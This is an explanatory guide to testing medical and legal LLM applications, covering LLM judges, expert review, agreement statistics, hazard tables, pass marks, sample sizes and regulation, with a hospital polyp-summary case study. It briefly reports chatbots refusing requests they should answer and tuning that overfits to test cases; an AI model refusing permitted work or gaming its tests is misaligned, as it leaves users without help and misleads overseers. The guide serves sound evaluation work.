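# Testing High-Stakes Medical and Legal LLM Applications with Fine-Tuned Evaluator Models and Human Experts

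## What is being tested, and who or what can score it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text. Hospitals build LLMs into applications that summarise patient records or answer patients' questions, and law firms use similar products for research and drafting. To test one of these applications, a team gives it realistic inputs and scores the outputs. In medicine and law, scoring is often the hard part because a wrong output can read as smoothly as a right one, and only a domain expert (a practising physician or lawyer) will see the difference. Experts are scarce and expensive, so test teams give part of the scoring to a second language model, called an LLM judge, which is sometimes trained further for that job.

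Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, has an application that reads a doctor's report on the growths (polyps) that a colonoscopy found in a patient's bowel and a pathologist's report on how the removed tissue looked under the microscope. The application extracts eight key facts, such as the number, size and tissue type of the polyps, and recommends when the patient should return, following the guideline of the US Multi-Society Task Force, a group of American specialist societies. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), a case study of an outside firm's test of the application, the hospital hoped to deploy it widely "without relying on manual human verification".

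Suppose the pathologist writes "tubulovillous adenoma, 8 mm, low-grade dysplasia" and the summary has "tubular adenoma, 8 mm, low-grade dysplasia". Everything else in the summary is right, and its recommendation follows from the facts it gives. A layperson would probably take the two terms for variants of each other. The US guideline calls for a repeat colonoscopy after seven to ten years for one or two small tubular adenomas, but after three years for a tubulovillous one of the same size (Tao and Yao, 2026, *Navigating the Terrain of Post‐Polypectomy Surveillance*), so the error would bring the patient back four to seven years late.

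Some experts might accept the recommendation too. Tao and Yao note that the European and UK guidelines do not call for surveillance colonoscopy in either case, and that pathologists often disagree about what counts as villous tissue. The recommendation is therefore an error only under the guideline the hospital chose, so whoever scores it has to know which guideline applies.

### The application and the model inside it

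Much published testing is of models. A developer gives the model a standard set of questions, often multiple-choice, and reports the share it gets right. The hospital needs to know how well the whole application works, including the model, its instructions, any document retrieval, the input and output filters, and the interface. A model's good exam score is weak evidence of that. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) warns that a model with strong leaderboard results may still fail once a developer adds specialist data, retrieval and filters. For instance, retrieval might fetch an outdated guideline, or a filter might block a question about an emergency.

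The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes output testing, which evaluates the application as a whole without examining its internal steps, from component testing, which examines those steps. Component testing is worth doing even when the outputs look fine, because an application can give a correct answer despite a fault in an earlier step.

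That happened at Changi. SoftServe, the testing firm, took about 100 anonymised reports that experts had already labelled and ran two separate checks, one on the extracted facts and one on the final recommendation. In some cases the recommendation was right although a fact behind it was wrong, because several findings can lead to the same interval. A test of the recommendation alone would have passed those cases, and the same misreading in another patient could have changed the advice. (The hospital kept its results confidential, so there is no public figure for how often this occurred.)

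### Four kinds of evaluator

An evaluator is whatever scores the output. The table below condenses the one in IMDA's guide, which covers three automated kinds, and adds the human expert.

| Evaluator | Works well for | Weak points | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: fixed code | Objective criteria, such as an exact match or a formula | Paraphrase, odd spellings, anything that needs interpretation | Low |
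| Prompted judge: a general-purpose LLM with written instructions | Open-ended text in large volumes | Can vary between runs, favour long outputs and share the application's own blind spots | Higher than a rule, far below an expert |
| Fine-tuned evaluator: an LLM with further training on one kind of judgement | One specific quality, such as grounding (whether a given source supports every claim) | May not carry over to other qualities | Training data and computing time up front |
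| Domain expert | Judgements that depend on professional knowledge and context | Slow; experts also disagree with one another | Highest per output |

SoftServe's rule-based scripts did most of the scoring at Changi. They compared each extracted fact with the expert's label, then ran the facts through the US guideline, which the firm had rewritten as Python code. The exercise required around 30 hours of staff time and almost no spending on LLMs. Scripts like these would catch the "tubular" slip every time if an expert had labelled the report. SoftServe's scripts missed some edge cases that nobody had programmed them to handle.

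A rule can check whether the interval follows from the two reports, but better code also won't let it tell from those reports whether the guideline is the right one for the patient. *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis* (Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool built for two English hospital trusts, with an LLM to extract the facts and fixed rules to choose the interval. The tool gave the correct recommendation in 96 of 100 cases at one trust and 93 of 100 at the other. A gastroenterologist then read the complete records of 127 patients and found that 32 of them belonged on a different care pathway, for reasons such as inflammatory bowel disease.

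A prompted LLM judge can score free text, and its main advantages over human experts are speed and price. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), LLM judges scored summaries of patient records on the same nine-part rubric (a written list of scoring criteria) that seven physicians had used. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples in its prompt, took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per summary, while the physicians took about ten minutes. Its scores and the physicians' had an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on numerical scores where 1 is perfect, of 0.818.

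The results were much worse in Rwanda. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared how five LLM judges and six clinicians scored answers to questions from community health workers. Human review cost $9.17 per answer, against about $0.12 for the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.1. That judge was also the best of the five, but it matched the clinicians on only four of eleven criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored too leniently and GPT-5 too harshly. No judge found any demographic bias in roughly 3,000 answers, though the clinicians did find some. Combining the judges into a weighted jury raised the number of matched criteria from four to five.

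The two studies' results differ partly because they measured agreement differently. Croxford and colleagues measured it across the whole rubric, while Williams and colleagues required near-equality on each criterion. A lack of local knowledge probably also contributed, since the five LLM judges in the Rwandan study worked from a simple prompt without the country's clinical guidelines. Those judges were also models from 2025. Current ones may do better, but a team would have to measure that for its own application before relying on it.

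Fine-tuning looks like the natural remedy, and IMDA's table credits fine-tuned evaluators with closer alignment to a specific standard and more consistent scores. Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit from the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, uses one: it pairs a benchmark for harmful content with LlamaGuard, a safety model from Meta, because LlamaGuard let fewer unacceptable responses through than the alternatives its makers considered. The evidence from medicine is more mixed. When Croxford and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the physicians' scores, its agreement with them rose from 0.332 to 0.560. That is a large gain, and it still left the model well behind o3-mini, which had no such training. A bigger open model, Mixtral 8×22B, barely improved. The training set held only 160 summaries, so this is weak evidence against fine-tuning as such,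 but it does show that "fine-tuned for the field" is no guarantee of a better judge. (How to do the training comes later.)

All of these comparisons use domain experts as the standard, but experts have rating habits of their own. In the Rwandan study, the odds of a higher rating from the clinicians were 2.65 times as high for answers that other clinicians had written. Williams and colleagues call this a bias, but it may partly reflect real quality that the LLM judges missed. We can't separate the two explanations from the ratings alone.

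IMDA advises that automated evaluators "should supplement (not replace) expert human judgement, especially in high-stakes evaluation". In practice, this means that experts score a smaller sample to confirm that the automated evaluator works as intended, and help interpret its results.

### What the 2025 pilot found

Much of this guidance is based on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025. It paired 17 organisations that had deployed LLM applications, including Changi General Hospital, with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and covered ten industries. The pilot required an outside party to test the application, not just its underlying model, and the application had to be live or in preparation for launch.

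LLM judges were the most common evaluator. The pilot's main report, AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, counts them in 14 cases, human reviewers in 13, rules in 10 and smaller models in 4, with most testers using more than one. The report concludes that LLM judges are often unavoidable because human review alone does not scale, but that they need careful prompts, extensive calibration against human scores, and monitoring for "silent failures". One of its warnings fits the Changi case closely. A standard summary-quality score may give every claim in the source equal weight, so a summary with the wrong number of polyps can still score well, even though that one mistake makes it useless to a doctor.

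The report is more emphatic about the need for experts at every stage, from choosing the risks and metrics to labelling test data, checking the automated evaluators and interpreting the results. Project teams underestimate how much of the experts' time this takes. The Changi team struggled to get new expert labels each time it wanted to test a small improvement.

These are the impressions of practitioners, some of whom sell testing tools. The organisers never asked to see the test results, so the pilot does not show how accurate anyone's LLM judge was. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists a successor programme that has matched deployers with testers since July 2025.

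### Measuring an evaluator

So a test team has a difficult choice between expert reviewers and an LLM judge. People trust expert review, but at ten minutes per summary, a physician would need about 167 hours to review 1,000 summaries, and a change to the application's instructions could mean repeating the whole review. At Croxford and colleagues' rates, an LLM judge would finish in about six hours for $50, but nobody knows how far to trust its scores until someone has compared them with those of experts.

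Rerunning an LLM judge is a weak test of whether its scores match human judgement. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, a 2026 study of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites earlier work in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that tracked a human panel's only weakly. Teams need to compare the judge's scores with people's, and the way they summarise that comparison can make a bad judge look good.

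Take 100 outputs. Experts find 5 of them unsafe, and the judge flags 4.

| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge does not flag | 4 | 92 | 96 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge and experts agree, which here is 1 + 92 out of 100, or 93%. Sensitivity, the share of unsafe outputs that the judge flags, is 1 in 5, or 20%. Specificity, the share of safe outputs that it leaves unflagged, is 92 in 95, or about 97%. Agreement is high even though the judge missed four of the five unsafe outputs, because nearly all the outputs were safe. A judge that never flagged anything would have higher agreement, at 95%.

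Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), corrects for this kind of easy agreement. pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the experts each flagged outputs at random at their own overall rates. Here the experts call 5% of outputs unsafe and the judge 4%, so by chance both would say "unsafe" 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 of the time and both "safe" 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912 of the time. These sum to a pₑ of 0.914, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that never flags anything has a kappa of exactly 0.

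Compare a real judge with almost the same raw agreement. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested one on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and a Mayo Clinic chatbot. On whether the chatbot had responded correctly, judge and physicians agreed 93.4% of the time, and kappa was 0.837. The difference is that failures were common there, 357 of the 1,285, and the judge caught 322 of them. In the terms used here that is a sensitivity of 90.2%, with a specificity of 94.6%. (The paper itself has these two figures the other way round, because it treats a correct response as the "positive" result. It's worth checking which convention a study follows before quoting its sensitivity.)

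Kappa can also be unreliable when failures are rare. If the judge in the table had caught one more unsafe output, kappa would have risen from 0.19 to 0.37. Kappa can even be negative when raters largely agree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 on one measure, although 78.6% of scores matched exactly and the rest differed by a single point. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures.

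Other researchers add statistics that are less sensitive to rare categories. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports two, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) and Gwet's AC1. In safety testing, these scores can again be high even when a judge misses most unsafe outputs. PABAK sets chance agreement at one half, so for a yes-or-no judgement it equals twice the observed agreement minus one. The judge in the table missed four out of five unsafe outputs but would still score 0.86 on PABAK and 0.92 on AC1.

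Sensitivity, the share of unsafe outputs the evaluator catches, shows those misses clearly if the raw counts are reported with it. But with only five unsafe outputs, catching two instead of one raises sensitivity from 20% to 40%, so a usable estimate needs far more unsafe outputs than a random sample of 100 is likely to contain.

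## Deciding which failures matter and what counts as a pass

The team has to decide which outputs are unsafe before it can count them, and that depends on what the application is for and who uses it. Two health organisations in the Singapore pilot had different priorities, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Changi General Hospital, whose application informs doctors, was most concerned about wrong facts and wrong follow-up advice. Synapxe, whose HealthHub assistant answers questions from the public, was most concerned about content that could harm someone's wellbeing, for instance on mental health or alcohol.

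Testing starts with a short written statement of the intended use. It should name the task, the user, the people the output affects, and any check made before someone acts on it. The user and the person affected are often different. At Changi, for example, a doctor reads the polyp summary, but the patient may come back too late if it is wrong.

### From intended use to a list of hazards

IMDA illustrates the next steps with a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and gives triage advice (how urgently a patient needs care). Suppose nurses in an emergency department use it and read every output before acting.

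IMDA describes two ways to list what could go wrong. A team can start with a comprehensive risk framework and remove whatever doesn't apply, or it can start with what matters to the organisation and the people affected. The first gives more assurance when the stakes are high, and the second is faster. A hospital can reasonably use both by asking clinicians how each kind of output could hurt a patient, then checking a framework for anything they missed.

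The table below does this for the chatbot. Most of the hazards come from IMDA's example. The ratings and pass marks are only illustrations, and a real team would get them from its own clinicians.

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood before testing | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary leaves out a drug allergy | High: possibly fatal | Medium: long, messy records | Hard gate |
| Summary adds a condition that the record doesn't contain | Medium to high | Medium | No more often than in summaries by staff |
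| Advice rates an emergency as routine | High: possibly fatal | Low to medium: a nurse checks | Hard gate |
| Advice rates a minor complaint as urgent | Low for this patient, but others wait longer | High | No more often than triage nurses do |
| Advice gives one ethnic group lower urgency for the same symptoms | High | Unknown | Gap between groups within a margin fixed in advance |
| A user extracts another patient's data | High | Low: staff only | Small routine test |

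IMDA rates severity higher when the output concerns a crisis such as suicide, when the people affected are vulnerable, and when the application is open to the public or connects to other systems. Likelihood rises when users can enter free text, when the task is complex, and when nobody checks the output. It can also rise if the developer has fine-tuned the underlying model, which may weaken its safeguards.

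If the hospital offered the same chatbot to patients at home, the table would change a good deal. No nurse would check the advice before it reached the patient, strangers could try to manipulate the chatbot, and its response to someone in a suicidal crisis would need its own hard gate.

Many organisations combine the two ratings in a matrix, which is fine for ranking most hazards. But before testing, the likelihood rating is largely guesswork, and a low guess can push a fatal error down the list. The guess about human checking is especially doubtful. IMDA warns that reviewers who face a large volume of outputs get tired or start to trust the machine too much. MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, provides some direct evidence of this in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). One project in the pilot monitored how clinicians at two hospitals used an AI device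 over 180 reports, and found a pattern of over-reliance at one hospital. Fatigue, time pressure, distraction and level of experience all contributed. Somebody should therefore measure how much a nurse's review, for example, lowers the likelihood of harm.

### Hard gates and comparative thresholds

A pass mark, or threshold, is the score the application must reach on a particular hazard. IMDA advises organisations to set it before testing, which forces them to think about what they would accept and stops them from changing it later to suit the results. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK public bodies, likewise has teams document target values, such as a maximum error rate, at the planning stage.

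A single overall score is a poor way to decide whether a medical application passes. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore government agencies that IMDA describes, runs 1,600 prompts against a chatbot and by default requires 95% of the responses to be safe, which permits 80 unsafe ones. This threshold is based on the assumptions that most users are benign and that no application withstands every attack. It is sensible for rude or embarrassing replies but would be far too lenient for missed heart attacks.

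Litmus deals with this by adding hard gates, which are types of failure where a single instance blocks release until the team has investigated and fixed it, whatever the overall score. IMDA recommends them for severe or irreversible harm, and its examples include self-harm and content that breaks the law. The main argument for hard gates is that they prevent good results elsewhere from offsetting a serious failure, such as a summary that omits a patient's allergy.

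Hard gates have two drawbacks. First, they reward excessive caution. A chatbot that sent every patient to the resuscitation room would never rate an emergency as routine, but it would be useless. Each gate therefore needs a second pass mark that limits the opposite error, which is why the table includes one for minor complaints rated as urgent. The testers of Changi Airport's chatbot measured something similar, the share of refused requests that it should have answered. Second, readers may take "zero failures" to mean that the application never fails, when it means only that no failures occurred in the test. IMDA warns that an application that passes may still fail in edge cases.

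For hazards where some failures are tolerable, the team needs a maximum acceptable failure rate, and often no law or guideline provides one. IMDA suggests comparing the application with something else, and in medicine the most natural comparison is with the people who do the job now. If triage nurses rate 12% of minor complaints as urgent, a chatbot that does so for 10% is an improvement, and requiring 1% would keep a useful tool from patients.

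But human performance is expensive to measure, because nurses have to work through the same cases and be scored the same way. The scoring may also be unfair. Clinicians in the Rwandan study gave higher ratings to other clinicians' answers, and a similar preference would bias the comparison against the chatbot. The chatbot could also be riskier than nurses at the same error rate, because a fault in it can recur with every similar patient until someone notices, while different nurses make different mistakes and a colleague may catch them.

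An earlier version of the same application is a much cheaper baseline. The team reruns the old cases and checks whether any results got worse. This catches damage from an update, but it can't show that the first version was good enough, and small declines can add up even if each new version is judged "about the same" as the last. The underlying model can also serve as a baseline, since building an application around it should not make it less safe.

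Comparing similar products helps a buyer choose between them, but all of them may be inadequate, and public leaderboards still mostly rank models rather than applications. Where nothing comparable exists, IMDA allows a team to run a quick test on a sample and set the threshold from the results. This is the riskiest option for a medical product because the threshold then reflects what the application can do, which may be less than patients need. A team with no alternative should at least keep the sample out of the final test.

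### Changing a pass mark after the results

IMDA allows teams to change thresholds after testing. A team may tighten a threshold if the harms turn out worse than it expected. It may also lower one with proper justification, for example if it has since added a downstream safeguard that makes errors more tolerable.

The second kind of change makes it easy to deceive yourself. Suppose the chatbot rates some patients with chest pain as less urgent than it should, and the hospital responds by sending everyone with chest pain straight to a nurse. The chatbot's advice on chest pain now reaches nobody, so a laxer pass mark for that advice is reasonable. The pass mark for the whole application, chatbot and nurse together, should stay the same, and the hospital should test whether the rerouting works, since a patient may write "tightness" or "heartburn" instead of "chest pain". If the hospital's only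 reason for loosening a mark is that 13% is close to 10%, it is changing the standard to fit the result.

Before changing a pass mark in light of the results, the team can ask whether it would have accepted the same reason before seeing them. It also helps to record the old mark, the new mark, the reason and who approved the change, and to have a clinician with no stake in the release date make the final decision on hard gates. After a fix, the team needs to test new cases, because rerunning the old ones shows only that the fix works on those.

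### How many cases a rare failure needs

If the application fails in a share p of cases, it gets through n independent cases without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a test of n cases finds no failures, the same formula gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n on the true failure rate p, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is the failure rate at which a run of n cases without failure would be 5% likely, and any higher rate would make such a run less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

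| Cases tested | Chance of seeing a 1% failure | Chance of seeing a 0.1% failure | Chance of seeing a 0.01% failure | Upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.01% |

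Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts per risk category (ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999)), not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA gives in a footnote. At that failure rate, 10,000 prompts would produce one failure on average, and the chance of seeing any is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. IMDA's figure would be nearly right for a failure rate of 0.1%, so it may have misplaced a decimal point. IMDA uses the figure to argue that brute-force testing for very rare failures may be impractical, and the correct number strengthens that argument.

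The more common danger is a test that is far too small. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Those numbers are enough to find frequent faults but too small for a hard gate. An application that passes all 50 cases could still have a failure rate of almost 6%, or about one patient in 17. A zero-failure rule is also easier to pass with fewer tests. An application that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of passing a gate with 100 cases and a 5% chance of passing one with 3,000. A hard gate should therefore specify the number of cases as well as require zero failures.

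Testing the dangerous situations separately reduces the number of conversations a team needs. Suppose 2% of the chatbot's conversations concern an emergency. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about 60 emergencies, and even if the chatbot handled them all correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate in emergencies would be 5%. If the team instead collects 300 emergencies and finds no failures, the bound falls to 1% of emergencies, or 0.02% of all conversations. Showing the same with a random sample would take about 15,000 conversations. A department with 100,000 conversations a year could still have up to 20 missed emergencies, and its clinicians should decide before the test whether that is acceptable.

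These calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble those the application will receive, and both assumptions are easy to break. Thirty rewordings of one chest-pain story are closer to one case than to thirty, and running one prompt thirty times shows only how much the answers to it vary. Red teaming, in which people or programs search for failures, is a good way to find rare ones, but the share of attacks that succeed isn't an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

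The formula also assumes that the evaluator recognises every failure. If it catches only a share s of them, the bound becomes about 3/(s × n). If none of 3,000 outputs is flagged, the bound is 0.11% for an LLM judge with 90% sensitivity, like the one that scored the Mayo Clinic chatbot, and 0.5% for a judge with 20% sensitivity.

### What regulators require

A hospital can't set all of its pass marks freely, because some medical applications are legally medical devices. Regulators in the EU, the US and the UK all start by considering what an application is intended to do, but as of late 2026 none of them offers a ready-made pass mark for an application like the chatbot. Most legal applications have no such regulator, so the constraints on their pass marks come largely from lawyers' professional duties.

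The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and a system can enter that class in two ways. The first, which the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) calls the product safety route, covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment. The second is a list of uses in the Act's Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage. The nurses' chatbot could qualify both ways, and its maker would then follow the assessment procedure in the medical device law, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

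A tool that only summarises records is a less clear case. EU law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, so a summarising tool meant to save typing may not qualify. Under the amended Act, a function that serves only convenience or efficiency also does not make something a safety component.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a risk management process, technical documentation, human oversight and appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness. Under Article 9, providers will also be legally required to test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set beforehand. Providers choose the thresholds but have to show that these suit the system's intended purpose.

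The July amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, largely because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Medical device law already applies and will continue to apply alongside the AI Act's duties, which the law firm Taylor Wessing calls a dual framework. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that makers can skip the matching duty in the AI Act.

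In the United States, the first question is whether the software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals decide about a patient's care. One condition is that the professionals can review the basis of each recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The nurses' chatbot might meet that condition if it showed which entries in the record led to its advice. A version for patients would not qualify for the exemption.

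The rules for generative AI that does count as a device are still under discussion. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) issued a discussion paper seeking comments on risk assessment, evaluation before a device reaches the market and monitoring afterwards. The paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports the idea (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). These criteria are close to IMDA's likelihood and severity, with independence representing the lack of a human check.

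Agreement on the details looks distant. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. Some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. A developer can use the two axes to plan its testing now but cannot yet claim to meet them as a standard.

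The most concrete evidence on testing LLM products comes from the UK's AI Airlock, the pilot that also revealed the over-reliance. In the pilot, the MHRA worked with manufacturers between May 2024 and March 2025 to try out ways of testing AI medical devices. Forty applied, five took part and four finished.

One of them, AutoMedica, makes SmartGuideline, which answers medical questions by retrieving passages from guidelines issued by NICE, England's clinical guidance body. On 436 questions, SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements), while a baseline model produced 23. This is strong evidence that SmartGuideline does better than the baseline, which failed on about 5% of the questions, but much weaker evidence that it would pass a hard gate. By the rule of three, zero in 436 is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.7%, or about one answer in 145, even if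 the questions were typical of real use. The MHRA similarly concludes that monitoring has to continue after release because hallucinations may be rare in earlier testing.

The pilot also showed that existing rules fit this kind of error poorly. The usual risk management standards for devices, such as ISO 14971, predate LLMs, and the MHRA found no consensus on how to apply them to hallucinations or to answers that vary from run to run. A manufacturer might treat a small hallucination rate as part of its performance claim, much as a blood test has a known error rate. But once an output enters a patient's record, a separate legal duty to keep accurate health records applies, and the MHRA says regulators need to clarify how this duty fits with device law. A chatbot that meets a 1% pass mark for invented conditions might therefore satisfy device law and still leave the hospital with a problem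 under the record-keeping duty.

In another project, Philips addressed the shortage of test data by using an LLM to generate 4,000 synthetic radiology reports, which automated methods and human reviewers then assessed for quality. The methods showed promise, but the MHRA was concerned about "circularity", where an LLM judging another LLM's output may share its errors and biases and so reinforce them. UK device regulations also don't define whether or how synthetic data can count as evidence of compliance. This gap matters for rare failures because generating cases is the cheapest way to reach the thousands needed to test for them. In theory, 4,000 cases without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.075%, but the number of cases doesn't help if the judge misses the errors the application makes.

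## Writing test cases and scoring criteria with domain experts

A test case consists of an input, such as a patient's question or a set of records, and a statement of what a good output would contain. Experts have to help write both, because a test team without them can easily write questions that no patient would ask, or criteria that reward a polite answer with the wrong dose.

### Where test cases come from

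Past records are the obvious source of test cases for an application that reads medical records. They contain abbreviations, gaps and contradictions that people wouldn't think to invent. But most records are routine, so a modest sample misses many of the unusual ones. *Medical Report Summarisation*, AI Verify Foundation's full case study of the Changi pilot, says the hospital's reports probably varied too much for 100 documents to capture. An expert also still has to label each case, because a record shows only what a doctor decided at the time. That decision may have been wrong, or the guideline may have changed since.

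Real user queries show how people phrase their questions. A patient may write "my chest feels tight on the stairs" without mentioning a heart attack two years ago. A team can collect such queries only once some version of the application, or a similar product, is in use. The queries reflect who chose that product and what those users have learned to ask it. Privacy rules may also restrict how the team can use them.

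Experts can write the cases that neither source supplies, such as a rare drug interaction or an emergency that looks like a minor complaint. These cases tend to be too tidy. A physician who invents a patient will usually include the detail that settles the diagnosis, which a real patient may not mention because they don't know it matters.

Synthetic variants are the cheapest test cases to produce. A language model takes a seed case and changes the patient's age, adds spelling mistakes or rewrites the question in the voice of an anxious parent. IMDA suggests this where good data are scarce. The variants have the same gaps as the seed cases, and a small change can alter the right answer, as when a patient asking about a painkiller becomes pregnant in the variant. An expert therefore has to check the expected answers as well as the wording. SoftServe used no synthetic reports at Changi because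 generating them wasn't feasible within the pilot, but it proposed them for later tests, with more abbreviations and findings from earlier examinations.

IMDA recommends that a test set include common inputs, inputs where accuracy is critical (such as questions about doses), and some inputs outside the application's domain, which it should decline. The higher the risk, the more effort a team should put into edge cases, the unusual inputs on which an application is most likely to fail. For the polyp summaries, these might include a size in centimetres instead of millimetres, or a report that quotes the results of the previous colonoscopy. Someone who reads such reports every week can list many of these cases from memory, while a random sample of 100 reports could easily contain none.

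### Public questions and exam questions

Public benchmarks are free and come with answers, but developers train models on web text that may include those questions and answers, so a high score may reflect memorisation. *Best Practice*, a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that cooperate on testing, recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. Published benchmarks can be partly protected. *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese medical benchmark (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), includes a "canary string" in every record, a unique marker that helps trace leaks into training data. LiveMedBench, another medical benchmark, collects new cases every week so that they are more recent than the training data.

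A hospital's own unpublished cases are safer, but if developers keep adjusting the application's instructions until it passes them, its score on those cases no longer predicts how it will do on others. SoftServe suspected that such overfitting might have affected the instructions at Changi, though it did not investigate further. The remedy is to keep the final test cases away from the people who tune the application.

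A human doctor's good exam result predicts good performance on many tasks that the exam leaves out. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How psychometrics can enhance AI healthcare evaluation* (2025) explains that this doesn't necessarily hold for AI, which can pass and still make mistakes that no doctor with the same score would make. GPT-4, for instance, reached a passing score on Japan's medical licensing exam. But language models taking the exam sometimes chose prohibited options such as euthanasia, which is illegal in Japan, and a pass mark based on the total score would hide these choices.

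The format of test cases also matters. Multiple-choice questions supply the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, which patients don't, so an exam made of them would measure little of a model's ability to seek missing information or communicate. When Hisada and colleagues tested 18 models on realistic consultations, the models did worst on "context awareness", which includes seeking information that the user has left out. Their ranking on communication also differed a good deal from their overall ranking.

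### Scoring facts and recommendations separately at Changi

In the Changi pilot, the hospital's staff and experts had labelled each historical report by hand with the eight key facts and the correct recommendation. The application normally writes these up as a paragraph, which is hard for a script to compare with the labels. So the hospital changed the application's instructions slightly to make it list the eight facts in fixed fields, and SoftServe extracted the recommendation.

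Besides comparing the extracted facts and the recommendation with the experts' labels, SoftServe designed consistency checks that need no labels. One checks whether the extracted facts are consistent with each other. For example, if the application reports no adenomas, it should not give a size for the largest one. Another applies the coded guideline to the extracted facts and checks whether the result matches the application's recommendation. SoftServe planned to run the same check on the experts' labels, which can also contain mistakes, but did not do so during the pilot.

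With two scores, each report falls into one of four groups:

| Facts | Recommendation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The application handled this report correctly |
| Right | Wrong | It read the report correctly but misapplied the guideline |
| Wrong | Right | It misread the report, but the error made no difference for this patient |
| Wrong | Wrong | It misread the report, and may have applied the guideline correctly to the wrong facts |

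Suppose the application reads a 12 mm tubulovillous adenoma as a tubular one. The US guideline recommends a colonoscopy after three years in either case, because the adenoma measures at least 10 mm. The application's recommendation is therefore right, and only the score for facts reveals the misreading. The same mistake would have mattered if the polyp had measured 8 mm. A test that scored only facts, however, would pass a report with eight correct facts and the wrong interval.

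The two scores also help developers decide what to fix. If the facts are wrong, the developers need to improve the extraction. At Changi, extracting one fact at a time appeared significantly more accurate than extracting all eight in a single pass. If only the recommendation is wrong, they could have fixed code apply the guideline. SoftServe also suggested showing the source text beside each fact, so that a reviewer could check "8 mm" against the pathologist's or endoscopist's words.

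An average over individual facts can still make the application look better than it is. If it gets each of the eight facts right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, all eight are right in only 85% of reports (0.98⁸). A team should report both figures. It should also confirm that the paragraph the doctor reads agrees with the fields the scripts scored, because the change in instructions means the two could differ.

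### Reference answers, grounding, rubrics and head-to-head comparison

The scripts at Changi compared outputs with a reference answer approved by an expert. This works well when the output is a number or a category. For free text, the simplest methods count shared words, so they penalise a correct paraphrase but barely lower the score for a serious error. For example, "Tubular adenoma, 8 mm, low-grade dysplasia" shares five of its six words (83%) with the correct answer, which has "tubulovillous" instead of "tubular". Methods that compare meaning handle paraphrase better but may still treat two similar terms as equivalent.

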